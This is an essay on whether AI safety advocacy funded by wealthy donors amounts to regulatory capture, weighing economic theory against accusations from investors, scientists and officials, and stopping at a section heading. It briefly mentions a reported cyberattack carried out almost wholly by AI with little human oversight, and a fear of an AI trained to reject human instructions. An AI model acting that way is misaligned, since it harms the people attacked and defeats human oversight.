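# Is donor-funded AI safety advocacy a form of regulatory capture?

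## What are AI safety advocates accused of?

Regulatory capture happens when an interested group steers regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Economists and political scientists mostly use the term for industries such as railways, airlines and banks. Since 2023, some venture investors, journalists and US officials have also applied it to the campaign for laws against severe risks from artificial intelligence. A few wealthy donors, some of whom have invested in AI companies, fund much of that campaign. The accusers argue that the laws would burden new companies more than established ones, and so protect the companies the campaigners say they want to restrain.

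The leading labs are the few companies that train the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Safety groups are nonprofits that research or campaign on severe risks from AI and rely mainly on donations. Many have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good and counts AI risk among its priorities. The best-known donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Their foundation, Good Ventures, makes grants on the advice of Coefficient Giving, a legally separate organisation that was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Third-party evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, test the labs' models or check their safety practices. Legislators and agency officials write and enforce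 the rules. The supposed victims are start-ups and the developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

Erick Erickson, a conservative commentator, laid out the full accusation in a September 2026 Townhall column. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had just proposed that the major AI companies slow down together and give desks in their offices to evaluators such as METR. Erickson replied that Anthropic's investors also fund the movement demanding that Anthropic be regulated, and that the same donors' nonprofits would supply the experts for any new agency. He argued that audits are a fixed cost that a large company can absorb but a start-up cannot. Erickson disclosed that Anthropic's own model, Claude, wrote nearly all of the column, so it is a useful summary of the accusation but poor evidence for it.

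### Why an industry might want regulation

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, and regulators design and run it mainly for the industry's benefit rather than to protect the public. He allowed for exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey. The phrase "regulatory capture" came from others. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used it in the article.

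Stigler's reasoning starts from the state's power to coerce, which no firm has. An industry can ask the state for money, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitutes (butter producers would like to suppress margarine), or fixed prices. Stigler used oil to explain why an industry so often prefers control of entry to money. American quotas on oil imports cost consumers $5 billion a year or more in higher prices, although he estimated that refiners would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash. But cash would have drawn new refiners, and each would have claimed a share. He therefore hypothesized that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry. His main example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, the federal agency that then regulated American airlines, which had not let in a single new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938.

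A small group can get such favours out of a democracy because a voter who loses a few dollars to a quota has little reason to find out about it. An industry that gains billions has a strong reason to organise, and it can offer a political party the votes and resources that parties need. Stigler tested the idea on truck weight limits in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to trucks. Texas and Louisiana capped the payload at 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railway, but at 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. Across the states, limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where roads were better, and where rail hauls were longer (so that trucks threatened the railways less). Those three variables accounted for about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks.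 A second test, on occupational licensing, gave weaker results, which Stigler himself described as not robust.

People who cite Stigler against AI rules tend to leave out what he wrote about small firms. He argued that small firms have more influence when decisions are made through politics than when they are left to the market. Under the original oil quotas, for example, the smallest refineries received import rights equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, while the largest received 3.8 percent. An AI law that does not apply below a certain level of computing power, cost or revenue would also fit this pattern.

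Later work in the same tradition also allowed that a rule can help big firms without being bad. Sam Peltzman, who extended Stigler's model in the 1970s, came to a less absolute view, which Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises with two examples. American drug law makes companies prove that a new medicine is safe and effective, and large firms bear that cost far more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 aimed to make banks safer but drove many small banks out of business. In either case, the public may still benefit overall. Likewise, proof that an AI rule benefits Anthropic would not settle whether it benefits the country.

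### The bootlegger and the Baptist

Stigler's account leaves out people who want a rule because they think it is right. Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, added them in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). In 1976 he had joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, where he reviewed proposed regulations and expected to teach the regulators some economics. He was surprised to find that many of them already knew it, and that industries did not always oppose costly rules. Some industry representatives even feared that he and his colleagues would get rid of the rules.

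Yandle's explanation rests on Sunday closing laws, which shut bars and liquor stores. Baptists lobbied for these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold illegal liquor, supported them too. Dwight Lee explains in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* that the ban removed the bootleggers' legal, taxed competition, but their financial interest might not have been enough to persuade a legislature to pass it. The Baptists gave politicians a reason they could defend in public. Yandle thought that such coalitions succeed most often where there is a real public concern to address. Because the Baptists' sincerity helps the coalition succeed, proving that a campaigner is sincere does not show that nobody profits from her campaign.

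In the AI version, the safety groups are the Baptists and the leading labs are the bootleggers. The analogy fits only loosely. Bootleggers never had to obey the closing laws, whereas a lab would have to comply with the rules it allegedly wants, and would gain only if compliance costs its rivals more. The accusers also claim that some donors both fund the safety groups and own stakes in the labs, and nobody in Yandle's example has that dual role.

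### How the idea of capture grew

In Stigler's account, industries got what they wanted by paying politicians in some form. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) surveys a literature that had added other routes: the revolving door between agencies and firms, pressure on officials, and lobbying through information. Information matters most for AI because a lab knows more about its own models than any official does, and an official who depends on a lab for facts may also adopt its opinions.

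James Kwak, a legal scholar, dropped the requirement of self-interest. In an interview with ProMarket, an online publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, he said he thought many financial regulators before the 2008 crisis sincerely believed in deregulation because rich, powerful and very clever people from Wall Street believed in it and had impressed them. He called this cultural capture. Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, wrote that it is hard to demonstrate because it is hard to tell apart from "plain old ideology". Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, conceded to his critics that regulatory decisions always have more than one sufficient cause.

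Kwak's paper appeared in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), now the usual reference on the subject. Its editors, Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter and David Moss of Harvard Business School, treat capture as a matter of degree. Capture is strong when the public would be better off if the government scrapped the regulation or replaced it wholesale, and weak when special interests reduce the regulation's benefits without eliminating them. Carpenter and Moss suspect that weak capture is fairly common, and they object to writers who conclude from any sign of industry influence that the rules should go.

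Carpenter and Moss also describe corrosive capture, in which firms use their influence to weaken rules or to stop agencies from applying them. They judge that most of the plausible cases of capture in recent decades are of this kind. One favourite tool under George W. Bush was preemption, in which federal laws displace state ones. In the AI dispute, then, companies and investors who lobby against regulation are open to the same charge as those who lobby for it, and the charge requires the same proof. Carpenter and Moss even think cultural capture is more likely to favour deregulation, since all firms can unite behind lower costs, while a barrier to entry sets some firms against others.

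### What counts as proof

The definition that Carpenter and Moss propose has three working parts: regulation moves repeatedly away from the public interest, it moves toward the interests of the regulated industry, and it does so "by the intent and action of the industry itself". From this they derive a standard of evidence. Anyone who claims capture ought to

- "provide a defeasible model of the public interest", that is, an account of what the public needed which argument or evidence could prove wrong;
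- show that policy moved "away from the public interest" and closer to what the industry, or another special interest, wanted;
- show that the industry meant to bring this about, and that its efforts were "sufficiently effective to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift".

Carpenter and Moss's standard for showing cause is looser than summaries tend to suggest. They ask for evidence that an industry's actions plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change, and they accept that experiments like those in medicine aren't possible here. But showing that the industry had a motive or benefited is not enough, because an industry may benefit from a rule by coincidence, through an official's mistake, or as a by-product of a rule that serves everyone. *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2013), a chapter of the same book, adds that the public's interest and the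 industry's may coincide on some points. Because they don't treat benefit alone as sufficient evidence, Carpenter and Moss disagree with Stigler, who held that one should infer the purpose of a law from its effects.

Much of the best-known evidence of capture fails this test. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, because the commission it had created would in time come to share the railways' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture. For Carpenter and Moss, it shows only that one observer with a stake in the outcome predicted capture. A leaked email in which an AI investor looked forward to friendly regulation would likewise show only what the investor expected.

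Erickson's column opens with the Civil Aeronautics Board, an example Stigler's argument about entry control relied on half a century earlier. Carpenter and Moss think it comes closer than any other American case to meeting their standard for capture, but it still falls short because they find proof that the airlines' own action brought about the policy "elusive". They grant that so high a standard may lead them to miss real cases, but they consider false diagnoses far more common at present. In the book's conclusion, they write that the older and more extreme diagnoses no longer have compelling evidence behind them.

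The hardest requirement to meet for AI is a model of the public interest. Some scholars would measure that interest by what democratic majorities repeatedly choose, others by welfare economics. Carpenter, in ProMarket, suggests looking to statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. That helps when an agency departs from its statute, but much less when the dispute is over whether to pass one, as it largely is with AI. In that dispute, an accuser would have to estimate how likely the feared disasters are, how far a given rule would reduce them, and how much it would slow progress and weaken competition. Erickson's column doesn't estimate any of these.

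### Five claims inside one accusation

What sounds like a single accusation consists of at least five claims, and each could be true while the others are false.

- *Donors gain when leading labs gain.* This depends on who owns what, and on whether a donor keeps the gain or has promised it to charity.
- *The donors' money moves policy.* A grant that pays for a policy paper has moved nothing until some provision of a law, or some official decision, would have been different without it.
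- *The rules raise barriers to entry.* A barrier to entry is a cost or legal requirement that a new firm must meet and that makes it harder to compete with established ones. Audits could be such a barrier by their fixed cost. Licensing, under which a company needs government permission before it trains or releases certain models, could be one by refusal or delay.
- *The labs want those rules.* A chief executive who calls for "regulation" in general commits his company to little. The position that counts is the one the company takes on a particular bill, with its lobbyists as well as in public.
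- *The stated fears are a pretext.* Advocates, donors or executives would have to disbelieve the dangers they describe, or at least exaggerate them knowingly.

The claim about barriers needs the most explanation because accusers name different victims. Erickson warns that a federal approval process based on model size would let Anthropic through and stop start-ups. But a threshold can also exempt start-ups, so the effect depends on how the rule is written. He then names Meta as the competitor most exposed, and says it made more than $60 billion in profit the previous year. An audit fee would not keep a company that profitable out of a market. If Meta is at risk, the danger must come from limits on the open models it gives away, which are a different barrier and require different evidence.

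Under Carpenter and Moss's standard for regulatory capture, the claim about donors' gains concerns motive, the claim about the labs' wishes concerns intent, the claim about money concerns action and cause, and the claim about barriers concerns effect. None of the five claims addresses the public interest. All of them could be true of a rule that enriches Anthropic's shareholders and is still worth having, as in a Peltzman case. The accusers therefore also need to show that the rules do more harm than good, which they more often assume than argue.

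The claim that safety concerns are a pretext provokes the most heated argument. But refuting it would not clear anyone of Yandle's charge, because the Baptists in his account were sincere. If the claim were true, it would discredit the advocates, but it would not show what the rules do.

### Three versions of the charge

Accusers also disagree, often without noticing, about who does the capturing, so their accusations rest on different claims. In one version, a lab captures the regulator through its own lobbying. In another, donors do so on the lab's behalf through the groups they fund. In a third, officials adopt a worldview and nobody seeks a profit.

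| Claim | A lab captures the regulator | Donors capture it on the labs' behalf | A worldview captures it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donors gain when labs gain | Irrelevant | Must be true | Irrelevant |
| Donors' money moves policy | Irrelevant | Must be true | Strengthens the case |
| The rules raise barriers to entry | Must be true | Must be true | Irrelevant; the harm may lie elsewhere |
| The labs want the rules | Must be true | Strengthens the case | Irrelevant |
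| The fears are a pretext | True, at least in part, of the lab's leaders | True, at least in part, of the donors | Must be false |

The classic version of the accusation is about a lab, and it has respectable academic support. In *Law Proofing the Future*, the law professor Gregory Dickinson (2026) argues against special legislation for new technologies. He says the benefits of badly designed technology rules go to a few firms while the costs are spread over everyone, so companies like Google and Facebook are likely to shape the rules meant to constrain them. Unlike Erickson, Dickinson gives an account of the public interest that a critic could dispute. He holds that general law on harm, fraud and contract can handle most of what AI brings, and that early statutes lock in mistakes. But he describes a general tendency, which does not establish that a lab is behind any particular AI bill. His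 argument also has little to do with safety groups and would be just as strong without them.

Safety groups themselves are accused of capture only when the charge is about their donors. This charge requires the most inferences, because the donors must have a real stake, their money must change policy, the change must favour the labs, and the donors must have intended it. A donor who owns shares in Anthropic and sincerely believes that advanced AI could kill many people might pay for the same campaign as a donor who cares only about profit. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, only the second donor would be attempting capture, because capture requires knowingly pushing regulation away from the public interest. Outsiders can't easily tell the two apart, so much of the argument is about motives. Actions against a donor's own financial interest, such as supporting rules that would hurt his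 investments or opposing rules that would help them, are better evidence of his motives than anything he says.

The worldview version of the accusation does not allege a profit motive. Catalina Goanta, Aletras and colleagues (2023), specialists in law and in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, come close to making it in *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)*. They count regulation as captured when it serves either the industry or special interest groups. They argue that the AI safety movement and its rivals in AI ethics have come to dominate the debate, so lawmakers might follow the most visible voices in industry and academia over a "silent majority" of researchers. They warn of this danger but do not trace any particular rule to it.

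It is doubtful that this should count as capture. Dorit Reiss (2014) notes that scholars have discussed capture by nongovernmental organisations, and Carpenter and Moss accept that activists can capture a regulation if the activists value some good, such as safety, more than the public does. But Carpenter and Moss also insist that a change in the intellectual climate is not capture by industry unless firms deliberately brought it about for their own benefit and the public lost by it. Officials may simply have read the safety groups' papers and been persuaded. If they were persuaded of something false, the remedy is to show that it is false, regardless of who paid for the papers.

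## Who has made the accusation, and what did they say?

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate hearing that the government should regulate AI. Companies usually oppose regulation, and within weeks venture investors were saying that the big AI companies wanted rules because their competitors would find them harder to obey. Prominent AI scientists said much the same that autumn, and US officials followed. By 2026 left-wing opponents of monopoly were making a version of the charge too, though the critics did not all accuse the same people.

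### The investors' case

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), made the best-known version of the accusation in *Why AI Will Save the World* in June 2023. He borrowed Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists but moved them from Sunday closing laws to Prohibition. His Baptists sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity. His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" and shut out start-ups and open-source developers. This part of his argument describes a lab capturing the regulator.

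Andreessen then blurred Yandle's distinction. He wrote that some of the Baptists are really bootleggers, because universities, think tanks, activist groups and media outlets pay them to attack AI. The passage links to, among other places, Stanford's institute for AI, the Brookings Institution and a grant announcement from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Alan Jacobs, a writer who annotated the essay page by page, objected that the Stanford researchers already had their jobs and had reported many benefits of AI alongside the dangers. Andreessen's reasoning also has a gap, because Yandle's bootlegger profits from the ban itself. A researcher whose salary depends on public alarm has a reason to exaggerate but earns nothing extra when a start-up fails to get a licence.

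Andreessen also called the fear of AI a cult whose wealthy donors had until recently included Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He wrote that its members, like those of earlier apocalyptic sects, expect a catastrophe that only a devoted few can avert or survive. This charge attributes the campaigners' position to their worldview, which does not fit well with the claim that the experts are in it for the money. His argument requires some campaigners who "really mean it" and others who are paid to say it, but he gives no way to tell them apart.

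Besides questioning motives, he made an argument about the public interest. He said that AI cannot want to kill anyone because it is not alive, that existing laws already forbid almost everything a criminal might do with it, and that the greatest danger is China taking the lead. If he is right about all of this, strict rules would have drawbacks and hardly any benefits. The first claim is weak, because a program does not have to be alive to pursue a goal that somebody gave it or that it acquired in training.

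Andreessen's evidence for capture itself was the Dodd-Frank Act. In his account, reformers wanted to break up the banks that were too big to fail, but the big banks took control of the legislation and are now much larger. The example shows that a reform can be captured, but not that any AI company was doing the same. In a podcast interview that July, he said that big companies wanted a "government-protected cartel", in which nobody could enter the AI business without fleets of lawyers and former officials. Confino (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies'*, reports that a spokesperson for a16z declined to say which companies he meant.

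Bill Gurley, a partner at the venture firm Benchmark and an early backer of Uber, had better evidence, but it came from other industries. *Bill Gurley rails against regulatory capture in AI* (Mollman, 2023) describes his September 2023 talk at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles, where he had the audience shout that regulation is the friend of the incumbent. Benchmark had invested in Tropos Networks, whose wireless equipment could cover a city centre with free internet access, an idea that hundreds of mayors liked. In Philadelphia the service threatened Verizon and Comcast, and by Gurley's account their lobbyists pushed bills through the Pennsylvania legislature to protect them. Other states soon passed similar rules. He told comparable stories about telecoms, electronic health records and Covid tests.

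In the Tropos story, Gurley named the companies, the legislature and the product that lost, but he had no such details when he turned to AI. He showed a newspaper headline about Altman's Senate testimony and said that the incumbents running to meet the government were spreading a negative message about open source "precisely because they know it's their biggest threat". The motive is plausible, but Gurley inferred it. Altman had told the senators that he did not want to slow down small start-ups or open-source efforts, though he added that they would still have to comply with some things.

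A remark by Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gives Gurley's suspicion some support. In March 2023, explaining why the company no longer published its models, Sutskever conceded that competition was for the time being a bigger reason than safety. He thought publishing models would one day be obviously unwise, because it would become easy to do great harm with them. So at least one lab leader knew that the safety and commercial arguments both favored secrecy. But he was talking about OpenAI's own models, and his remark doesn't show that OpenAI wanted the government to stop others from publishing theirs.

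Gurley closed, to loud applause, by crediting Silicon Valley's success to its distance from Washington. Steve Blank, a veteran entrepreneur who teaches start-up founders, argued in *Even the Smartest VCs Sometimes Get it Wrong* (2023) that this was poor advice for a company entering a regulated market. Gurley also proposed a reform, which was to disclose every political donation to the public as soon as it was received.

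### The scientists and open models

In October 2023, shortly before the British government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, Yann LeCun, one of the field's best-known researchers, made the accusation in an interview with the Financial Times. He said that the leading companies had a superiority complex and believed that only they could develop AI safely, and that they wanted "regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety". LeCun was then the chief AI scientist at Meta, which had released its Llama models for others to build on and so stood to lose from limits on open-weight models.

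On 29 October, in a post that DailyAI reproduced, LeCun wrote that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were the ones lobbying on a massive scale and trying to capture the industry's regulation. (A report in The Decoder listed Sutskever instead of Amodei.) He was addressing Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, a safety group. LeCun said that Tegmark, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were "giving ammunition" to people who wanted to ban open research, but he did not call Tegmark corrupt. Hinton and Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, had begun to warn about its dangers.

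This matches Yandle's model exactly, with sincere scientists and companies that use them. LeCun also warned that if regulation killed open-source AI, a few companies on the American West Coast and in China would control the systems through which people get their information, and he feared for democracy and cultural diversity. That forecast is open to dispute, but it concerns the public interest and does not depend on anyone's motives.

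Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team and teaches at Stanford, went further than LeCun. According to TechNewsWorld's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI*, he told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open source, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". LeCun accuses companies only of exploiting that fear. Ng's claim that they create it is much harder to defend, because people with no company to protect were writing about the danger long before there was a market for chatbots. The claim that companies amplify an existing fear would be easier to defend.

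In December 2023, Ng compared AI to electricity and called the fears of catastrophe "vastly overhyped" in his *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (Ng, 2023). In *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk*, a later letter to his newsletter's readers, he compared AI rules to the laws in some American states that require hundreds of hours of training to braid hair for money. Braiding carries a small risk of spreading lice or infection, but he thought no regulation at all would be better than those training requirements. The comparison works only if the risk from AI is also very small, which is the point in dispute. Ng does not object to every public measure, and in the same letter he said he was glad that the US government took cybersecurity seriously. He and LeCun would both regulate applications, such as a medical device that uses AI or a website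 built on a chatbot, but not the engineers who train the underlying model.

The most precise version of the complaint about open models came from a16z, in a Wall Street Journal opinion piece. The firm criticized an argument Hassabis had recently made, that nobody can recall an open model once bad actors have it. It contended that the true purpose of such talk was to suppress open source and deter start-ups. According to the firm, large companies could even praise open models in public, because they knew the rules would start to apply once an open model became good enough to threaten them.

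This argument matters because defenders of AI laws usually point out that a threshold exempts small developers. But a developer whose model approaches the leaders' in quality may cross the threshold just as it begins to compete. On a16z's account, a threshold would protect incumbents by exempting only companies that do not yet compete with them. Whether real thresholds work this way depends on where a law sets them and what it requires above them. Licensing could stop a newcomer, whereas a duty to publish a safety plan would probably cost it little.

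Some who followed the dispute did not accept that regulation serves big companies just because big companies support it. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*, published during the Bletchley summit, argued that not every safety rule is regulatory capture and pointed out that challengers as well as incumbents were asking the government to intervene.

### Senators and the White House

In November 2024 Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Attorney General Merrick Garland about foreign influence on American AI policy. He focused on nonprofits rather than companies, and his main example was the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group that began at Oxford. He asked whether it should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do political work in the United States for foreign principals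 to disclose it.

Cruz's charge resembles the donor version, but with a foreign interest in place of a lab's profits. It could hold even if no one owned shares in OpenAI or Anthropic, but only if a foreign principal directed the group's work. Foreign residence alone does not prove this, and the group's best-known funder, Open Philanthropy, was American.

At the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance brought the argument back to the companies. He said that when a massive incumbent asks for safety regulation, officials ought to ask whether the rule would benefit the public or the incumbent. He named no company and gave no example. The question is sound, and Carpenter and Moss would want officials to ask it of incumbents who seek less regulation too.

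David Sacks, an investor and a host of the All-In podcast, gave the accusation its name while he was the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. An article sympathetic to him on the site Freedom Bunker traces his suspicion to a May 2025 episode of the podcast. He said there that Anthropic and Amodei had a pattern of making "the most sensationalist version" of what could be a legitimate concern, and gave Anthropic's earlier warnings about biological weapons as an example. He accepted that people could reasonably worry about mass unemployment or a superintelligence beyond human control, but he saw no evidence for the level of alarm and thought there was an agenda behind it. He was accusing Anthropic of exaggerating, a milder charge than Ng's.

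On 14 October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic on X of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he said was harming start-ups. He was responding to Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who runs its policy work and had just written about why the systems his company builds frighten him.

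The post makes two claims that need different evidence. The first is that Anthropic spreads fear as a strategy. Clark's essay does little to prove that intent, since he might have written the same words whether he was frightened or calculating. The second, that Anthropic is mainly responsible for the states' activity, looks weak. State legislators introduced hundreds of AI bills in 2025, and many concerned deepfakes, chatbots or automated hiring rather than the catastrophes Anthropic warns about. Anthropic's influence on the few bills about severe risks is a more serious matter, and the charge is at least possible there.

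Clark called the attack perplexing. Amodei answered at greater length on 21 October 2025, in a statement on Anthropic's commitment to American leadership in AI. He said start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He pointed out that SB 53, which Anthropic had supported as a California transparency law for large developers, exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million. He also said Anthropic would prefer a single federal standard and had opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate had rejected by 99 votes to 1.

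The exemption is a good answer to the charge that SB 53 burdens small firms, but a weaker answer to a16z's argument, because a challenger that grew large enough to worry Anthropic could also outgrow the exemption. Amodei's point about customers is limited too. Most start-ups that buy Anthropic's models build products on top of them and never train a rival model, so Anthropic could wish those companies well and still prefer fewer competitors. But he did show that "startup" covers two groups with different interests, and Sacks had not said which one he meant.

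LeCun returned to the subject weeks later, after Anthropic reported a cyberattack in which, it said, AI did nearly all the work with almost no human oversight. Senator Chris Murphy had responded to the report by calling for tougher regulation. The Decoder reports that LeCun accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to scare people into accepting rules that would shut out open models. By then, he and Sacks were attacking the same company in nearly the same words. This time, the accusation concerned a particular document, whose findings other security researchers could examine.

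### From "regulatory capture" to "cartel"

In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on the military's use of its Claude models, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote on X that the company had cloaked itself in the rhetoric of effective altruism to force the armed forces to submit. This dispute was about the terms of a contract, and a company that loses government business by insisting on its terms is not capturing a regulator. The post is still relevant to the accusation because a member of the cabinet was now treating effective altruism as a hostile influence in its own right, without claiming that anyone profited.

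Some accusers now speak of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". The phrase plays on President Eisenhower's "military-industrial complex", the alliance of generals and arms makers that he feared would acquire too much influence. It implies that the safety groups, their donors and the labs form a single system sustained by fear of disaster. That is a claim about money and coordination, and the phrase is not evidence for it.

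Sacks attacked the idea of an AI equivalent of FINRA, which people in the industry were discussing in August 2026. FINRA is the body through which American securities brokers regulate themselves under government supervision. Sacks said that Amodei and Hassabis were behind the idea. According to Freedom Bunker, he argued that the "self-regulating" part was cover for a new agency that would report to the government and would test and approve models before release. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the state motor vehicle offices known for long queues, and predicted that models would wait in line while China won the race. He said the agency would become "pure regulatory capture".

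This is the most concrete statement of the charge that Sacks has made, because approval before release is a form of licensing. But delay and capture are separate objections. A queue that holds up every model also holds up Anthropic's and Google's, and it helps them only if waiting hurts smaller rivals more. It may well do so, since a start-up with one product earns nothing while it waits, but Sacks did not make that argument. It is also not obvious that a body answering to the government would suit the labs better than one they run themselves. His conclusion could still be right, since the Civil Aeronautics Board was a government agency and protected the airlines, but he would have to explain why this agency would do the same.

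In September 2026, Sacks attacked what he called an industry cartel, a word Andreessen had used three years earlier. In economics, a cartel is an agreement between competitors to restrict what they sell or keep prices up. Unlike regulatory capture, it doesn't need a regulator. If the leading labs agreed among themselves to slow down, the obvious way to judge the agreement would be under antitrust law. It would become capture only if the government adopted the agreement and imposed it on companies that hadn't joined.

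Amodei's next proposals would have done something like that. The second part of his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 30 November 2026, sets out principles for AI legislation. He proposed mandatory safety tests for advanced models, government power to block their training and release, limits on how fast AI systems may improve themselves, and extensive access to the companies for independent evaluators. He added that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by six weeks or more because of worries about security and alignment.

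Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, asked whether Amodei was "unaware of what his own lobbyists have been pushing for". He wrote that the regulatory capture "could not be more obvious", and that the gap between Amodei's high-minded words and his operatives' actions was just as obvious. This accusation is better than the October 2025 one because outsiders can check it. A company's lobbyists support or oppose particular clauses, so if Anthropic argued in private for a weaker law than Amodei described in public, outsiders might find evidence in the drafts and lobbying records. But such a gap would not by itself amount to the capture Sacks had warned of. Lobbyists who quietly weaken a strict law relieve their company of a burden, and whether that hurts newcomers depends on which burdens they remove.

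Sacks's biggest worry about AI, according to a post that circulated on 1 December 2026, is that a company will train a superintelligence to see itself as a new species, with moral status and the freedom to reject human instructions. He called this a recipe for Frankenstein, and he had Anthropic's Claude in mind. So part of his complaint is that Anthropic is creating the kind of danger it warns about, which would be a reason to regulate Anthropic.

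### The critics on the left

Matt Stoller, a writer who campaigns against monopolies, voiced a similar suspicion from the other side of politics. In *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (2026), he wrote that executives at the top AI companies had spent a month engineering "a slow-motion panic". His essay first appeared in September, one day before Amodei published the first part of "We Must Pace the Frontier". It followed the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned publicly that superintelligent systems might destroy the world. Another Anthropic employee, Evan Hubinger, then said that most of his colleagues agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at 10 percent.

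Stoller pointed out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of several trillion dollars, which would make many of the worried employees rich. He also doubted that the leading labs had a sustainable business, since they were probably unprofitable and faced cheap open-source competitors from China. A company in that position would clearly benefit from rules that keep competitors out.

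Like Andreessen, Stoller describes effective altruists as nearly religious and brings up Sam Bankman-Fried. He says they believe that an elite of hyper-rational people can guide humanity. But his main target is the labs, so his essay belongs with the version of the accusation in which a company captures the regulator and the movement mostly provides a pretext. Unlike Andreessen, he grants that the technology is improving and that some dangerous events have occurred.

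The Coxon episode fits his thesis less well than he suggests. Coxon had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and accused both of gambling with people's lives. An executive who wanted to stage a panic for his company's benefit would hardly choose a departing employee who calls that company irresponsible just before it sells shares. Executives might still use such a warning to their advantage afterwards, which would fit LeCun's argument about ammunition.

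Other critics on the left worry about a different alliance between AI companies and the state. The AI Now Institute, a research group that opposes the concentration of power in technology, published a piece criticising OpenAI, Oracle and Meta for seeking long-term partnerships with the Trump administration. The companies justify their growth as necessary to compete with China, while a few of them accumulate land for data centres and large federal contracts. This accusation of favouritism is against the government in which Sacks served and does not involve safety groups.

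### Where the two camps part

Both camps believe that a few companies are trying to shape AI law for their own benefit, and that talk of human extinction helps them do it. Neither wants a handful of firms to control the technology, but they disagree about where those firms' power comes from.

Andreessen thinks heavy government regulation is the main threat to new companies, a view Vance and Sacks share. He would let the big companies, which he calls "jewels of modern capitalism", build as fast as they can, and start-ups too. He would put no regulatory barriers on open source and leave the rest to competition.

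The antimonopoly writers think the power already exists, without any law to create it. Von Thun and Hanley's *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI* (2024) traces it to big technology companies' computing power, data, capital, technical expertise and wider range of products and services. A start-up that needs a rival's chips or cloud servers faces a barrier to entry even without an AI law. The report recommends antitrust enforcement against anticompetitive practices, stronger merger control, and competition rules for digital markets that also cover AI.

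*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* favours rules that companies must follow from the start over antitrust cases brought after the damage, and concludes that regulation can help firms that build products on top of AI models. It also says that open-source development, in which a16z, Gurley and LeCun place so much hope, may be "only an imperfect substitute" for other kinds of competition. If that is correct, Andreessen's plan would leave the largest companies about as strong as they are now.

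Europe's AI Act divides the camps in a similar way. Ng objects that the Act imposes onerous reporting requirements on developers of general models, including open-source projects, though he approves of some of its rules on applications such as software that sorts job candidates. The Irish Examiner opinion article *Big Tech shouldn't be writing the rules for AI* defends the Act, arguing that technology is not above the law, and recommends that smaller countries also invest in open models suited to their own languages and needs. It objects that Big Tech's influence leads to weak or late rules.

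The two camps could therefore call the same law captured for opposite reasons. Sacks sees a statute that makes only the largest developers publish their safety plans as a first step towards a licensing system that will favour Anthropic. An antimonopoly critic may see it as the least that the labs could get away with. Carpenter and Moss call this second kind of capture corrosive, meaning that companies weaken a rule that the public needs. To support that complaint, a critic would need to show that the labs' lobbyists removed stronger provisions, while Sacks would need to show provisions that they added.

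## What have press investigations found since 2023?

Proving regulatory capture requires evidence that donors' money changed policy, and reporters have looked for it since 2023. They have established who paid whom, often to the dollar, but have found far fewer laws, clauses or official decisions that would have been different without the payments. Later articles also tend to reuse the findings of the first, so there is less independent evidence than the number of articles suggests.

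### The fellows in Congress

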